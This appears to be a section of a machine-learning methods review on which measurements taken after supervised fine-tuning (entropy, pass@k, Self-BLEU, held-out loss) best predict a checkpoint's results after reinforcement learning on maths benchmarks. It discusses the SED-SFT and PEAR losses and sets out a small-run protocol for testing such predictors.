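Figures from *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) show how much the choice of measurement can matter. The table compares three checkpoints on MATH-500.

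| Amount of SFT | Token entropy | pass@1 | pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.281 | 9.7% | 23.4% |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
| Too much | 0.024 | 15.8% | 27.0% |

Choosing the highest entropy would select the first checkpoint, the highest pass@K would select the second, moderate checkpoint, and the highest pass@1 would select the third. The paper treats the third as overtrained because it puts almost all its probability on single tokens.

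### Text diversity and losses that preserve it

Measures of wording and meaning have much less evidence behind them. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) provide a small direct test in *SED-SFT*, which reports Self-BLEU for several SFT losses along with reinforcement learning results. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 20,000 examples and then trained both with GRPO.

The SED-SFT loss adds a penalty of (p − ½)² to the ordinary loss, where p is the probability of the training token. The penalty slows the rise of p towards 1 but does not stop p from reaching it, because the combined loss is still lowest at p = 1. At p = 0.9, the gradient that raises p is 28% as large as in ordinary SFT. A mask removes the penalty at positions where the model's two or three most probable tokens already have nearly all the probability, because there is little real choice of token there.

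The table gives average accuracy over eight maths benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. DFT is a loss that reweights each training token by the model's confidence in it. Lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording.

| SFT loss | Self-BLEU, Llama | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.1 | 22.3%, 35.7% | 43.3%, 56.0% |
| DFT | 51.3 | 25.4%, 31.0% | 54.2%, 55.4% |
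| GEM | 38.5 | 20.6%, 32.7% | 40.9%, 55.5% |
| SED-SFT, no mask | not reported | 21.5%, 35.1% | 42.2%, 56.6% |
| SED-SFT | 35.6 | 22.0%, 37.7% | 42.3%, 57.2% |

Accuracy after SFT predicted the final score poorly. Across the five losses, the rank correlation between the two was −0.1 for Llama and −0.3 for Qwen. Choosing the loss with the highest accuracy after SFT would have meant picking DFT for both models, with a regret of 6.8 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen.

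Self-BLEU did better on the four Llama models for which it is available. More varied models tended to have higher final scores, with a correlation of 0.8, and the most varied model scored highest. But a random ordering of four models gives a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six, and GEM produced more varied text than ordinary SFT but had a final score 3 points lower. Self-BLEU was also computed on answers to AIME problems, of which these Llama models solved at most about 2% before reinforcement learning, so it measures almost entirely the variety of wrong answers.

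The SED-SFT intervention offers modest support for the idea that preserving variety helps. It started slightly below ordinary SFT on both models and finished 2.1 and 1.2 points above it. But the gain depends on the settings. Chen, Liu and Meng tried six combinations for Llama, with final scores from 34.2% to 37.7%, and their headline result is the highest of these. The median is 35.7%, the same as ordinary SFT. The results have no error bars, so random variation between training runs could explain some of these differences.

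Text diversity may predict downstream usefulness better when measured only on correct answers. The comparisons of GEM with ordinary SFT on best-of-N and of two Olmo 3 models on majority voting both suggest that variety and coverage tend to rise and fall together. Neither shows that a text diversity score improves the prediction once pass@k is known. The matched pair of GEM and ordinary SFT models proposed earlier for reinforcement learning could also test that.

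### The rival explanation

Zhang and colleagues argue that SFT prepares a model badly for reinforcement learning when the SFT answers are unlike the model's own, because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples. A step in a teacher's solution may be useful only if the next steps follow the teacher's approach. A model that learns to take that step but rarely continues as the teacher did will start solutions that it can't finish.

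Their method, PEAR, gives each training token a weight that depends on what comes after it. The weight is the probability of the rest of the answer under the model, divided by its probability under the teacher. Suppose a solution to the dollar problem opens with "Five". If the teacher would write the rest of that solution with probability 0.72 and the model with probability 0.09, the opening gets a weight of 0.125, so the model learns much less from it. Over a long answer, the ratio can become extremely large or small, so Zhang and colleagues limit its range and also offer versions that work on blocks of tokens.

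After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.3% on logic puzzles with PEAR and 13.1% with ordinary SFT on the same data. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 35% with PEAR and 5% with ordinary SFT, a difference of nine problems out of 30. These are the best cases among six models. PEAR models also changed less during reinforcement learning, as one would expect if SFT had left them closer to the answers they later sampled.

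This explanation is hard to separate from the loss of variety. PEAR reduces the push towards answers that the model would not have written, so it probably also preserves more of the model's original variety. A result in favour of PEAR could therefore support either explanation. Held-out loss does not separate them either, because for a fixed dataset it rises with the distance between the teacher's distribution and the model's.

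Kang and colleagues' experiment with short solutions is evidence against a simple version of the mismatch account. They describe the shortest solutions as closer to what the model would have written, yet training on these led to worse final results than training on random ones. But short solutions also tend to be for easier problems, which may matter more than their closeness to the model's own writing. A cleaner test would compare training on the model's own solutions with training on a teacher's solutions to the same problems, matched for correctness, length and number of methods. If the model trained on its own solutions still did better after reinforcement learning, that would show that mismatch matters independently of variety.

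### Matching the measurement to the decision

The best measurement depends on the decision, so the table lists the best-supported option for each. The resource estimates assume the tester already has the trained checkpoints.

| Decision | Measurement | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to train on one dataset before RLVR | pass@64 and held-out loss | 256 answers per problem for pass@64; very low for the loss | Fairly good for maths, from 26 models in one study; weak for code |
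| Which dataset to use before RLVR | pass@64 on hard problems | 256 answers per problem | Fairly good for maths, from 29 models in the same study |
| Which SFT loss to use before RLVR | A short RLVR run from each candidate | High | Direct, but early leaders may not win; pass@1 and pass@k have both changed order |
| Which of two checkpoints with similar pass@1 to train further | pass@k at large k | Hundreds of answers per problem | Moderate, mainly from robots |
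| Whether GRPO will have a signal at the start | Share of degenerate groups on the training problems | A few dozen answers per problem | Exact for the start of the run; does not forecast later collapse |
| Which checkpoint to use with best-of-N or voting | Accuracy with the real selector at the planned N | Several times N answers per problem, plus the selector | Direct |
| Whether open-ended answers have become too alike | Semantic diversity among answers of similar quality, with a human check | Moderate | Direct for this purpose; little evidence that it predicts RLVR results |

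Entropy has no row of its own because no decision in the table depends on it. It takes little enough compute to record for every checkpoint, and a sudden drop is a reason to look at pass@k and the answers themselves.

### Checking a predictor on a few runs

A team that often chooses between checkpoints for reinforcement learning can test a predictor on its own models before relying on it. The most informative runs use checkpoints that the predictor and pass@1 rank differently. If both measures rank the same checkpoint higher, the results of reinforcement learning can't show which measure predicts better.

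1. Before any reinforcement learning, fix the predictor, including k, the temperature and the set of problems. Fix the final score and the training budget too, since the winner may depend on the budget.
2. Measure every candidate, using different problems from those in the final test.
3. Train one candidate two or three times with different seeds. If these runs differ as much as the candidates are likely to, no predictor can rank the candidates reliably from single runs.
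4. Choose pairs of candidates in which pass@1 favours one and the predictor favours the other. Use each candidate in only one pair, and take the pairs from several SFT runs if possible.
5. Run the same reinforcement learning on both members of each pair, and count how often the predictor's choice wins.
6. Record the regret as well, so that a narrow win does not count as much as a large loss.

Six pairs take 12 runs. If the predictor were equally likely to win or lose each comparison with pass@1, it would win all six with a probability of 1.6%, and at least five with a probability of 11%. Three pairs are too few to show that the predictor is better than pass@1, because it would win all three by chance one time in eight. They can still show a large regret, which may be enough reason to reject a predictor.

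Estimating final scores also requires a fitted line. When Kang and colleagues fitted the line to only three models, pass@64 predicted the results for other datasets with an average R² of 0.89 for Llama and 0.94 for Mistral. For training settings, the averages were 0.80 and 0.52. A team choosing between datasets may therefore need only a few calibration runs, while one choosing the length of training should expect larger errors.
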